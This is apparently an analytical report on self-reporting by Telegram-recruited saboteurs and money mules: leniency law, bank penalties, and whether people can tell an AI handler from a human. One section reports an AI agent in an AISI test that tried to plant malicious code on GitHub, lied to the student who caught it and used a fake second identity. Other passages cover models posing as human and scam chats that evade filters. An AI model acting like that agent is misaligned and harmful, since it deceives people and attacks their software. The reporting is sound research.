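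Shame mostly keeps people silent. One support organisation says scam victims hesitate to tell their families because they expect to hear "how could you fall for that?" Shame is probably worse for a Ukrainian who has burned a soldier's car, because his neighbours may call him a traitor. Professionals in the Home Office study also thought mules held back from reporting because they feared losing their accounts and didn't know whether anyone would treat them as victims.

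Missing pay has a less clear effect, and probably leads many more recruits to quit than to report. One mule noticed that no money was left in the account for them and realised "instantly" that it was a scam and that there would be consequences. A recruit whose handler doesn't pay has less reason to continue and may be angry enough to talk. But he may also keep working in the hope of getting his money, and if he quits, he has no particular need to go to the police.

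ICCT found few pro-Kremlin sympathisers among saboteurs, so loyalty to the sponsor seems to matter for only a minority of them. Loyalty to friends and partners probably keeps more people quiet. Some recruiters also exploit recruits' decency. One mule who raised concerns received messages accusing them of jeopardising the recruiter's livelihood.

Conscience is hard to identify as a motive, because anyone who confesses to the police has good reason to mention it. The best evidence in the Home Office study is indirect. Police officers who gave talks at universities found students were less likely to get involved after hearing the money might come from crimes such as human trafficking. This suggests that learning whom the work serves can change people's minds, but the evidence rests on the officers' impressions, and the students had not yet accepted any money. Another officer said young people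 cared little about a criminal record but were "horrified" to learn they might be refused finance for a new phone.

Advice from a relative or partner looks like the most important of these causes, at least among mules. Of the four interviewees who reported themselves, three (Josh, Linda and Leanne) had help from their families. Harry, who stayed silent, had told nobody.

This is plausibly because a relative has usually taken no money, hasn't spent weeks listening to the recruiter and can judge the story afresh. Talking to someone at home may also interrupt the recruiter's pressure, which leaves little time for thought. Mules described daily calls and messages until the first transfer was complete, and one said there was "no chance for me to sit back and think".

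Four people are too few to settle the matter, and the causation may partly run the other way, since someone already inclined to report is more likely to tell their parents. Relatives can also advise silence, and a family that successfully kept quiet wouldn't appear in a study like this one. Many people have nobody suitable to ask. Of the 99 mules in the survey, 58% had felt lonely or isolated in the past five years, and a saboteur's closest friend may be the person who took the job with him.

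The rule can include these causes if we count fear, shame and loyalty as reasons to stay silent, and guilt and continued threats as reasons to report. It then fits almost any behaviour, so it predicts less, but it still helps show which reasons a government can change. For example, a government can change the law, though it can do little about shame within a family.

### Who escapes punishment under the law

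Ukraine, Poland and Germany all offer something to people who come forward, but the offers differ in how early a recruit must act and whether they cover arson or bombing.

| Provision | What a recruit can gain | How early | Arson or bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Criminal Code art. 111(3) | Full release from liability for treason | Before doing anything to carry out the task | Only if the task is undone |
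| Poland, Penal Code art. 131 | No punishment | During an attempt, or earlier for some offences | Perhaps preparation, but not a completed attack |
| Poland, ABW Act art. 22b | ABW may decide not to inform prosecutors | After spying, or before a terrorist attack | Planned terrorism |
| Germany, Criminal Code ss. 98(2) and 99 | A court may reduce or waive punishment | No fixed deadline | No |
| Germany, Criminal Code s. 87(3) | A court may reduce or waive punishment | In time to prevent any sabotage the person knows of | Preparation only |
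| Germany, Code of Criminal Procedure s. 153e | Federal prosecutors may drop the case | Before learning that the authorities have discovered the act | Preparation, but not the arson itself |

Ukraine's parliament rewrote the articles on treason and sabotage in March 2022. Treason ordinarily carries 12 to 15 years in prison, but 15 years or life under martial law. The definition includes "assistance in subversive activities against Ukraine", as quoted in English in KHPG's *The practice of application of Article 111 of the Criminal Code*, so a fire set on Russian orders can count as treason.

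Under art. 111(3), a Ukrainian citizen escapes liability entirely if he has taken no action to carry out the task and voluntarily tells the authorities about the task and his link to the foreign state. This covers a recruit who agreed to an arson attack and then changed his mind. But read literally, he loses this protection as soon as he sends one photograph. The rule for foreigners who spy is more lenient. Under art. 114, a foreigner who has already spied can escape liability if he stops and reports it, and if this helps prevent harm to Ukraine.

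A recruit who didn't know whom he was working for may be in a stronger position than the wording suggests. Treason requires intent, so he could argue that what he did before he learned the truth was not treason, and that he has done nothing since. But prosecutors might not believe him, and not knowing who the sponsor was is no defence to a charge of burning someone's car.

Article 113, on sabotage, has no release clause of its own. A recruit facing that charge would have to rely on the general rule that someone who voluntarily abandons a crime before completing it isn't liable for that crime. Someone who voluntarily hands in explosives isn't liable for possessing them, which matters for recruits who find a bomb in their bag.

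The SBU doesn't seem to advertise release from liability much. Its campaign page, *Burn the FSB-man*, stresses "the inevitability of punishment" and doesn't mention release. A teenager who agreed last night and regrets it this morning may be able to be released from liability entirely, but he would have to find that provision in the Criminal Code himself.

In Poland, Article 131 covers what is known as active repentance. Stefańska explains that it protects someone who attempts certain crimes, including espionage, if they voluntarily stop and disclose all the important circumstances to the authorities. But espionage hardly has an attempt stage, because a person who acts for a foreign intelligence service has already committed the basic offence, even if he has passed on nothing of value. This may be why Pavan, who had achieved almost nothing, went to prison.

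Before the 2023 reform, art. 131 also covered people who had only offered their services or collected information to pass on later, if they made a serious effort to prevent the planned crime. The reform made it a crime to prepare for sabotage, with a sentence of six months to eight years. According to Burczaniuk, lawmakers reworded art. 131 only to fit the new offences, and it applies to less harmful ones, which he doesn't list. Preparing for sabotage is probably one of them, but a completed arson attack probably isn't. A recruit who starts an attack and then voluntarily prevents the damage can also rely on the general rule for attempts.

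A less visible route runs through the ABW, the internal security agency. If someone has spied, or seems to be planning a terrorist crime, the head of the ABW may decide not to inform prosecutors. In return, the person must voluntarily disclose everything and agree to cooperate in secret. This is the most generous Polish offer, because it is open to someone who has already spied. But the decision belongs to the agency, which would presumably prefer recruits whose handlers still trust them. A recruit has no way of knowing in advance whether he qualifies. (Any successful cases would also be secret, which is another reason why published cases may miss people who came forward early.)

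Section 98 of Germany's Criminal Code covers people who work for a foreign power to obtain state secrets. If they voluntarily stop and tell a government office what they know, the court may reduce the sentence or impose none. Zaytsev and Filipenko (2018) note that section 94, on treason itself, offers no such incentive. Under section 98, the court must impose no sentence if the foreign power pressured someone into the work and he voluntarily stops and reports immediately.

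Low-level agents are more likely to face section 99, which covers collecting information for a foreign intelligence service in general. It includes only the discretionary part of the section 98 offer, so a recruit under pressure has no guarantee. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2017/541 zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2025), the government bill behind this year's tougher sentences, kept this clause and moved it to a new paragraph. The bill also proposed up to five years in prison or a fine for less serious cases. A recruit who took a few photographs and came forward might hope for a fine or no punishment.

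A separate rule, Section 87, punishes people who prepare for sabotage on orders from abroad. The court may again reduce or waive the punishment, but only if the person reports early enough for the authorities to prevent any sabotage he knows about. Someone who has already set a fire also faces an ordinary arson charge, and can expect leniency on that charge mainly if he put the fire out himself before it did serious damage.

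Section 153e of the Code of Criminal Procedure is the most useful provision for a recruit who learns late who directs him. Federal prosecutors, with a court's consent, may drop a case if the person helped avert a danger to the country's security after the offence and before learning that the authorities had discovered it. Telling an official what he knows about the spying operation can count as help. The provision covers spying and preparing for sabotage, but not ordinary arson.

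All three countries reserve their best terms for people who haven't carried out the attack, and Ukraine reserves them for people who have done nothing at all. But deceived recruits often learn the truth from a harsher second task or a news report, after they have already done something, so many don't know they need leniency when the law offers the most. German law fits their situation best, at least for those who only took photographs, but leniency there is up to a court or prosecutor, so a frightened recruit can't rely on it as he could on a guarantee.

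### What happens to mules who come forward

British money mules have a legal defence that suits deceived recruits unusually well. A mule who starts to suspect something partway through has a defence if they report it on their own initiative as soon as they practicably can. A report after the transfer can also count if the mule had a good excuse for not making it earlier. A mule who never suspected anything probably hasn't committed the main money-laundering offences, because the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires that the person knew or suspected that the money came from crime. However, bank staff and police officers told Jeffreson and colleagues that a mule who was unaware of the crime had still broken the law.

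The police also have milder options than prosecution, such as giving a first-time offender a cease-and-desist notice. The notice describes the suspected conduct and warns of prosecution if it happens again. The person doesn't have to sign it. It is unlikely to show up on basic or standard criminal record checks, though it may appear on an enhanced one. Officers considered these notices especially suitable for unwitting mules, but forces use them inconsistently, and nobody has properly evaluated whether they work.

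Some of the mules who spoke well of contacting the police had mitigating circumstances, such as domestic abuse, so a mule who knowingly took part shouldn't expect quite the same treatment.

Banks are a bigger problem for recruits than the police. A bank can freeze or close the account, and it can place a fraud marker with Cifas, which warns other members about the customer. Of the 99 mules surveyed, 7% said they had markers on their credit file and 9% said they had trouble opening a new account. One interviewee learned that the marker would affect their credit for six years. They couldn't get a credit card or borrow to replace their windows, and they had to stay with a more expensive mortgage provider to avoid a credit check. They thought they would have been homeless if they hadn't already owned a property.

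This interviewee appears to be Kathryn. If so, she got the marker even though she went to the police. But she went as a victim, which may have affected how the bank saw her.

Fraud markers change the decision rule, because a marker may last just as long for a mule who reports as for one whom the bank catches. If so, its length doesn't affect which choice is better, and reporting is better only if the bank is more likely to catch a silent mule than to mark one who comes forward. Suppose a bank would catch 30% of silent mules and marks half of those who report themselves. With a six-year marker, a silent mule can expect 1.8 years with a marker (0.3 × 6), and a mule who reports can expect three (0.5 × 6). At these odds, a mule who cares mainly about keeping a bank account does better to stay silent, even if the police would be lenient.

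Banks could change this cheaply by promising not to mark customers who report a first transfer before the bank asks about it. Mules in the survey similarly asked for "safe ways out" for people who realise only afterwards that they have broken the law. One wanted anonymous reporting because people who would like to stop are "worried about blackmail threats or getting into trouble". An anonymous helpline would make a first conversation less risky. A call wouldn't count as a self-report unless the caller later gave a name, but the helpline could provide the outside advice that seems to have helped Josh and Linda.

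### Does leniency bring people forward?

There seems to be no study of whether leniency makes recruited saboteurs or money mules more likely to report themselves. The closest evidence, from price-fixing cartels, tax evasion and organised crime, offers some support for leniency.

Since 1993, the US Justice Department has promised automatic immunity to the first company that reports a cartel before an investigation has started. In a 2009 study of two decades of American cartel cases, Nathan Miller estimated that this policy raised the detection rate by about 60% and cut the formation rate by about the same percentage. He had to use a model because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. The direction of both effects still seems credible, because the number of discovered cartels rose after the policy began and later fell.

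Cartel members differ from recruits. They have lawyers who explain the offer, they know one another, and only the first to report gets immunity, so each has reason to hurry. A lone recruit has no such reason, but two friends who burned a truck together are more like a cartel, and a promise of more lenient treatment for the first to report might work on them.

Tax evaders are more like lone recruits, because each decides separately whether to confess. From 2009 to 2018, the US tax authority, the IRS, ran a programme that offered people with hidden foreign accounts reduced penalties and protection from prosecution if they came forward. About 56,000 taxpayers used it or a related programme. About 18,000 came forward in 2011, but only about 600 did in 2017. The offer was available for most of this period, so leniency alone can't explain the fall. Most willing taxpayers had probably already come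 forward.

The offer also came as Swiss banks began handing over customers' names, which made detection much more likely. Niels Johannesen and colleagues estimated in a 2020 study that the enforcement campaign led about 50,000 Americans to disclose foreign accounts. Most of them simply started declaring the accounts outside the official programmes, without admitting that they had broken the rules before. If recruits similarly report the handler but not their own tasks, a leniency offer could bring in a lot of useful information while barely raising the number of recorded self-reports.

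Italy's 1991 programme for mafia members who cooperate with the authorities is a closer comparison. Antonio Acconcia and colleagues found in 2014 that it appeared to strengthen both prosecution and deterrence. But many of the members who cooperated were already in custody when they began to talk, so the result mostly concerns confessions after arrest.

Leniency would probably lead more recruits to report, but only those who have heard of it and expect the authorities to keep their word. A well-publicised guarantee might raise the self-report rate from 10% to between 12% and 20%. This range is a guess, but it fits the evidence reasonably well. The effect would be larger where people think capture is likely. In Germany, a recruit may expect never to hear from the police, and so may do nothing even when the offer is generous.

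The main argument against such an offer is that it could make the first task look safer. Lawmakers in some countries give traitors no special exemption, perhaps because they fear it would create a sense of impunity. Under the decision rule, a recruit with a 40% chance of capture and a ten-year sentence faces an expected four years in prison. The option to confess later reduces that to 20 months. At a 10% chance of capture, the offer changes nothing, because he expects only one year if he stays silent and so would not confess. Leniency therefore makes the job look safer mainly to people who think they are likely to be caught, and fear of prison would otherwise have deterred many of them.

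This objection is much weaker for recruits who are truly deceived. Someone who believes he is filming a car park for an insurance company doesn't think about sentencing before he accepts. The objection does apply to recruits who suspect something and tell themselves they can always get out later, and there may well be many of them.

How much harm this does depends on whether the offer still applies after an attack. Handlers usually pay only after they receive proof, so someone who accepts an arson job planning to report it before lighting anything earns little or nothing. A release clause like Ukraine's therefore gives people very little reason to join. An offer that covers completed attacks is riskier because a recruit could keep the payment and still get a short sentence, though few people would accept 20 months in prison for a promised $1,500.

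The American cartel figures suggest that leniency can also deter people from joining a cartel, since each member has to worry that another will report first. Handlers of low-level agents have less to fear, because they can replace a recruit who talks. But a teenager may still be less willing to set a fire with a friend if he knows the friend can go to the police the next morning and get off lightly. For that to work, only the first to report should get the best terms, and no one should get them twice. Otherwise both friends could do the job, go to the police together and try again with another handler.

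## How would a recruit find out that the handler is an AI?

Learning that the handler is an AI can affect a recruit's decision whether to turn himself in only if he learns it before the police catch him, and recruitment over Telegram would hide an AI well. Most recruits know the handler only as a name in a chat, accept payment in cryptocurrency and don't expect to meet anyone, so an AI that never phoned or turned up would seem normal to them.

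UNN's *In the Kharkiv region, an agent of the Russian Federation* describes a man who was looking for a relationship in Telegram chats and ended up scouting Ukrainian positions for a "woman" he met there. After his trips, he sent her voice messages about what he had seen. The SBU says Russian intelligence officers created her account. The account's operators could have used a language model to request the same information, and he probably wouldn't have noticed.

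### What people did and what software did

Only the opening of the conversation with the "Privet Bot" account seems to have been automated. When the undercover reporters opened the chat, they saw programmed menus for choosing a language and a country, and a ready-made greeting in Russian appeared at once. After that, a real person seems to have written the messages, according to OCCRP. He was brisk and sometimes rude, and he added smiley faces in odd places. On Telegram, "bot" can mean any account with some automated features, with or without AI. OCCRP doesn't explain how it could tell that a person was typing, so its judgement is plausible but unproven.

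In the Kharkiv case of July 2026, the only known use of AI was to make an image that helped deceive the recruit. A 69-year-old man tried to shoot Ihor Obolienskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Khartiia Corps. Censor.NET's *69-year-old attacker's gun misfires in assassination attempt on Obolienskyi* reports that the gun misfired, while the Ukrainian news outlet TSN reports two failed shots. The SBU says Russian handlers had posed as SBU officers and told the man that the commander was working for the enemy. As proof, they sent him an AI-generated image of Obolienskyi on Red Square in a T-shirt with the letter Z, a symbol of Russia's invasion (Censor.NET's *Assassination attempt on Khartiia commander Obolienskyi*). LBC's *Inside Russia's growing army of 'disposable' civilian agents recruited on Telegram* mentions several images, but the SBU describes one.

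According to the SBU, people did everything else. They gave him the order and had a courier bring him the pistol. TSN, citing the broadcaster Suspilne's sources, reports that the man still insisted during his arrest that he had acted for Ukraine's security services. He said the person who gave him the gun had introduced himself as a serving SBU officer.

An AI can't hand over a pistol, but it could hire a courier like that one over Telegram, just as it hires everyone else. A recruit who has met the courier has seen a real person working for the organisation, and would have even less reason to suspect that an AI was writing the messages.

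A similar mixture of AI images and human work deceived a soldier in the Donetsk region. According to UA.News' *The SBU exposed a soldier in Donetsk Oblast who had been recruited*, Russian intelligence used AI to create pictures of women who didn't exist, then registered dating accounts in their names. One "woman" promised him a date in return for his brigade's coordinates. UA.News doesn't report that AI wrote any of the messages.

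Some criminals already let software write much of the conversation while a person stays in charge. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance scams run from compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are trafficking victims. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish and translate messages, and to draft replies based on a target's chat history. No operation the researchers heard of had handed the whole trust-building stage to AI, mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper.

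A handler who uses AI to write messages is still a person, because someone decides what to send. If a recruit concluded from the machine-like phrasing that his handler was an AI, he would be wrong, even though an AI wrote the text.

### Can people tell?

In text, people often can't tell a language model from a person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a test with 284 participants. Interrogators exchanged messages with both a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had been told to act like an introverted young person who used internet slang, interrogators chose it as the human in 73% of games. With the same instructions, they chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without a character to play, the two models were chosen in only 36% and 38% of games, so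 the result depends heavily on how carefully someone sets up the model.

Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) got almost the opposite result with GPT-4 in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. GPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference. But recruits often have weeks to notice something odd, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on five-minute games.

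An AI is becoming less likely to give itself away through poor command of a small language. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), 36 people completed a similar test in Finnish on a platform built at the University of Helsinki. Judges had to put written questions to both a person and ChatGPT 5.2 at least three times before giving a final verdict. The researchers concluded that the model passed. A Russian handler with weak Finnish might look more suspicious than the model.

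Voice was a much better test, at least in early 2026. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and reply in speech. All of them passed as human significantly less often than the 50% expected if listeners couldn't tell, and the worst passed only 7% of the time. Experience with AI helped listeners more than their age or other personal characteristics did. Newer voice systems may well do better. A recruit would also need the handler to agree to a call, and a refusal would prove little, since a human spy also has reasons to keep his voice from being heard.

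In all these tests, participants know that a machine is involved and look for it, which makes detection easier. A recruit has no such warning and usually no second conversation to compare. The WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues is therefore the closest to a recruit's position.

Researchers told 22 volunteers that they were studying how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted for a week with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and didn't know that one was an AI. The researchers had built the AI to send short bursts of text, make small typing errors, wait before replying and go offline at night. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% of the volunteers agreed to the AI's request, and 18% agreed to the human's.

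The compliance figures are probably a poor measure of how much better an AI would be at recruiting, because the two partners recommended different apps and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals. But the AI did stay hidden. Some volunteers had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know too much, but nearly all of them eventually decided it was a person. When the AI forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted that.

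Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. Guessing would have produced about 11. The researchers put this down to hindsight, but it also suggests that the volunteers had seen enough clues and hadn't thought to use them. If so, simply telling recruits that some handlers are machines might help more than teaching them what to look for. (A recruit with one handler would do worse than the volunteers, who only had to choose between two.)

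### A student who argued with an AI agent

In July 2026, an AI agent put pressure on real people who had not joined any experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had set several models a hacking challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, took 17 of these actions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so ordinary users wouldn't normally encounter a model set up this way.

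In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a program on GitHub, a site where developers share their work. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, spotted the code and posted a warning. The agent replied under an invented name that the code was harmless. It then supported its own claim through a second account, "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, and pressed the program's maintainer to accept the change.

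In a Reuters interview that NDTV republished as *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, Demir said the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He ran the code in an isolated environment and used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to check his conclusion, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer then rejected the code.

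Demir thought his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me". He learned it was an AI only when AISI contacted him. By then he and the maintainer had already done the right thing by checking the code, without needing to know who wrote it. He said the discovery left him more sympathetic to the view that AI companies should be more cautious.

Neither man had accepted a task, so neither had anything to confess. Demir's warning resembles reporting a recruitment approach. The WhatsApp volunteers are a closer match in one way, because some installed an app at the AI's request and then learned that they had been talking to an AI. One said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." But the app was harmless, so they had no reason to call the police. In neither case did anyone turn themselves in after learning that an AI had been directing them.

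### Five routes to the truth

| Route | Before or after arrest? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The AI admits what it is | Before | Its operator can tell it not to |
| It makes a telling mistake | Before | People excuse mistakes, and human handlers make them too |
| The developer or platform warns the recruit | Before, if someone notices in time | The developer may not know whom to warn |
| Investigators announce it | After, for the recruit in the case; before, for some others | They need evidence of how the handler worked |
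| The recruit asks and believes the answer | Before | The answer may be false |

An AI handler is unlikely to admit that it is an AI if its operator doesn't want it to. Gressel and colleagues instructed three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, to pose as human, then asked each one five questions, such as "Are you an AI?", 20 times per question. None of the 300 answers contained an admission. Newer models may behave differently, but an operator can choose the model least likely to admit being an AI.

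An AI acting as its own sponsor might hide what it is without being told to. AISI says nobody told its agent to deceive anyone, and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Anthropic called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). This was one agent in unusual conditions, so it shows that such a system can hide what it is, but not that it usually would.

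The handler's mistakes are more promising evidence, but they are ambiguous. In romance scams, several workers often share one persona, so a persona that forgets yesterday's conversation may just have a different worker on shift. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre or used a standard trick, such as telling the other side to ignore all previous instructions. Most made small talk instead. A recruit has even less reason to try such tactics, because the handler owes him money.

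A warning from a developer or platform may come too late. AISI was able to work with GitHub to notify the users its agent had dealt with because it had run the agent and had the records. A criminal sponsor won't volunteer such records. If the sponsor uses a commercial model, the developer may see the conversation without knowing whose Telegram account receives the replies. The developer can't see the conversation at all if the sponsor runs an openly available model on its own computers.

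Automatic filters could alert a developer to the problem, but they don't catch friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 artificial romance-scam chats, and none identified the scam. Meta's tool did catch 98% of artificial tax scams, which contain open threats. A filter might therefore catch an AI handler that orders arson but miss one that asks for a photograph of a railway station.

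Telegram can at least reach the recruit directly. After OCCRP's reporters contacted it in 2024, it blocked many users in the EU from opening the channels that had advertised Privet Bot. Those who tried saw a notice that the channels "violated local laws". A recruit who sees such a notice learns that something is wrong, but not whom or what he has been talking to.

Recruits are likely to believe an announcement by investigators, but it normally comes too late for the recruit whose case led to it. After the Kharkiv shooting, the SBU urged people not to obey supposed officers who contact them on messaging apps (Slovo i Dilo, a Ukrainian news site). The warning came too late for the man the SBU had just detained, but it may have helped others talking to the same handlers. To issue a similar warning about AI handlers, investigators would have to know that a handler was an AI. Polish investigators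 couldn't identify "Andrii", so they may not have been able to prove that he was human.

Asking directly is easy, but it may leave a recruit more mistaken. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study asked in 19% of games. One WhatsApp volunteer asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer her. He said he was typing between work projects, she believed him, and from then on she was "really convinced". A recruit who hears a plausible denial may stop looking for clues.

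A reasonable guess is that 2% to 10% of recruits with a well-concealed AI handler would realise that the handler was an AI before the police caught them. This estimate rests mainly on 22 volunteers who chatted for one week, so the true figure could easily be outside that range. The share would probably be several times higher if the authorities had already publicised a real case. It could be close to zero if the AI gave its orders through human intermediaries, because the recruit would then be chatting with a person.

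### Wrong guesses

Recruits can also mistake a human handler for an AI, and the way some journalists describe Privet Bot could lead them to do so. UNITED24 Media's *Telegram Bot Allegedly Recruits Pro-Russian Supporters in Europe for Espionage and Sabotage* retells the OCCRP investigation as if "the bot" had questioned the applicant and suggested the targets, although it also mentions a "bot administrator".

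As long as AI handlers are rare, most recruits who think they have one will be wrong. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 recruits have an AI handler and 35 of these (70%) recognise it. Of the 950 with a human handler, 190 (20%) wrongly suspect an AI. Then 225 recruits believe their handler is an AI, and 35 of them (16%) are right.

A recruit who wrongly believes his handler is an AI can still go to the police because of that belief, so the number of people who report an AI handler would be a poor measure of how many AI handlers exist. The count would also miss AI handlers whose recruits never suspected them. If such a recruit went to the police because of a threat or a missed payment, he would describe a man called Andrii or a woman he had met in a dating chat.

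## Would learning that the handler is an AI make more recruits report?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people become more likely to turn themselves in when they learn that an AI has been giving them orders. The nearest experiments suggest that people are slightly less willing to follow instructions from an AI than from a person, but provide almost no evidence that they are more willing to report an AI. Learning that their handler is an AI might therefore lead more recruits to quit, but not many more to go to the police.

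### Taking orders from an AI

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott ran four online experiments with 1,701 participants to see whether people follow an unethical instruction less closely when it comes from an AI supervisor. In the first three, participants imagined being a personnel officer at a company in financial trouble. They had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, an assistant with a two-year-old child. After they had named a figure, a supervisor told them that single parents miss more work, so the cut should be $4,151. The supervisor was either a person called Alex Davie or an AI program called CompNet. Participants then named a final figure, and the researchers calculated how far each had moved towards the supervisor's:

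adherence = (final choice − first choice) / (supervisor's figure − first choice)

Someone who first proposed $1,151 and then raised it to $1,901 would score 0.25, because they moved $750 of the $3,000 between the two figures.

The fourth experiment was more realistic because participants believed real money was at stake. Each recommended a bonus for a partner they had been able to chat with briefly. The supervisor then told them to give only 8 cents, when the average was 50, on the grounds that parents of young children are often tired or distracted.

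| Experiment | Average adherence, human supervisor | Average adherence, AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay cut, written instruction | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 2. Pay cut, voice message | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 3. Pay cut, voice message | 0.42 if described as empathetic, 0.26 if not | 0.27 |
| 4. Partner's bonus | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The gap is consistent but small. In the fourth experiment it was 0.29 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person with a human supervisor would have followed the instruction more closely than a randomly chosen person with an AI supervisor about 58% of the time. People with an AI supervisor still moved more than a quarter of the way towards a figure whose only justification was prejudice against single parents.

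The researchers thought people might follow an AI less because they see less of a mind in it, meaning less ability to think, plan and feel. Their evidence for this was mixed. Describing the AI as able to feel emotions and giving it a human voice made people see more of a mind in it, but didn't make them follow it more closely. But when the researchers described the human supervisor as bad at planning and empathy, people followed the human only about as closely as they followed the AI.

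A handler who sends curt orders from a screen name may already seem a lot like that second kind of human supervisor. If so, a recruit would already have little respect for "Andrii" and would lose little more on learning that he is software. The discovery might matter more to a man who has been scouting military positions for a "woman" he met in a dating chat. Age may matter too, since older participants discounted the AI's instructions more than younger ones did, and many of Ukraine's recruits are teenagers.

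People also comply less with an AI than with a human when asked to do something good. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, report six experiments with 1,642 participants, including pilot tests. In one, participants imagined receiving a 10,000-yuan bonus while a colleague's child needed heart surgery. When a human manager suggested giving 5,600 yuan, they moved on average 72% of the way towards that sum, compared with 47% when an algorithm suggested it.

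Xu and colleagues attribute this to people worrying less about being judged by an algorithm. In another experiment, they told some participants that the supervisor would count a donation in their personal evaluation, and others that it wouldn't. Participants complied clearly less with the algorithm than with the human only when the donation counted.

People who refuse an AI's requests to do something wrong, but also disregard its appeal to help a sick child, probably just find software easier to refuse. A recruit who feels that way can stop replying and has no particular reason to call anyone. If people disobeyed an AI only when it asked for something wrong, that would look like moral resistance, and a recruit who felt it might well go to the police.

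Even this small reduction in compliance may disappear if the AI is well designed or argues well. When Xu and colleagues gave the algorithm a friendly name and had it introduce itself in the first person, compliance rose from 0.42 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 for a human. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people moral dilemmas and found that an AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did. A handler on Telegram also has a name and a life story, and can give recruits reasons to comply.

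Experiments with physical robots are also mixed. In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) ran a milder version of Stanley Milgram's study, in which an authority tells people to give what they believe are real electric shocks to someone in the next room. Obedience was very high whether a professor or a robot gave the orders, and according to Science in Poland, 90% of participants followed every instruction. But the researchers tested only 20 people with each authority, so even if 18 had obeyed the professor and only 12 the robot, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

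A later study by some of the same researchers did find that people obeyed a robot less than a human. When told to change the extensions of computer files, a very dull task, 75% of participants obeyed a human supervisor and 63% obeyed a robot, according to SWPS University. They took 82 seconds per file for the robot and 23 for the human. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes an earlier experiment in which a small, child-like robot got 46% of participants to keep renaming files for 80 minutes, even after they had indicated that they wanted to quit. A chat account is probably easier to ignore than a robot in the room.

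Mere suspicion that the handler is an AI may change very little. In the experiments in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people who didn't know whether they were dealing with a human or a language model treated the other side about as well as people who knew it was human.

### Outrage, cheating and whistleblowing

How angry people get, and what they do with their anger, matters more for reports to the police than whether they refuse an AI's orders. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review, describes research in which people felt less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, perhaps because they assumed the algorithm had no prejudiced motives. If this applies to handlers, a recruit may be less angry at having been used by a machine than by a person.

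The weaker outrage people feel at biased algorithms may not extend to an AI handler. A biased algorithm looks like a mistake, whereas a handler who sends someone to a park with a bomb and a false story looks like a murderer. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* summarises a study in which people regarded real harms caused by AI as moral violations. In an experiment reported in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants gave an AI's decision a lower average score for morality than a person's (53 against 62) but didn't rate it as more wrong or less permissible. Whether outrage is weaker therefore seems to depend on the kind of wrong, and nobody has measured this for orders to commit crimes.

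A recruit who learns that the handler is an AI could also cheat it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person. Dishonest people also preferred to deal with the machine. A recruit might send an old photograph of a railway station, or a video of someone else's fire, and collect the payment. This would waste the sponsor's money, but the police would learn nothing, and a recruit earning money this way has a good reason not to tell them.

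People also behave less honestly when they can delegate the act to a machine. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, participants were paid according to the die roll reported. When they reported it themselves, 95% were honest. When they handed the job to an AI and only had to choose how much it should favour profit over accuracy, 12% to 16% were. A recruit takes orders from the AI rather than giving them, but he may find it just as convenient to think that the machine did the planning and he only carried a bag.

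*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind, and warned that AI can become a moral scapegoat. A recruit who blames the AI may feel he has nothing to confess, or he may find it easier to tell the police what happened because he sees himself as its victim.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Leib and colleagues as finding that advice from an algorithm could encourage dishonesty but did little to promote honesty. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether it mattered if people knew where the advice came from, and found that it didn't. This is some evidence that learning about an AI's role may change little. But the participants knew the source before they acted, and none of them had been deceived for weeks.

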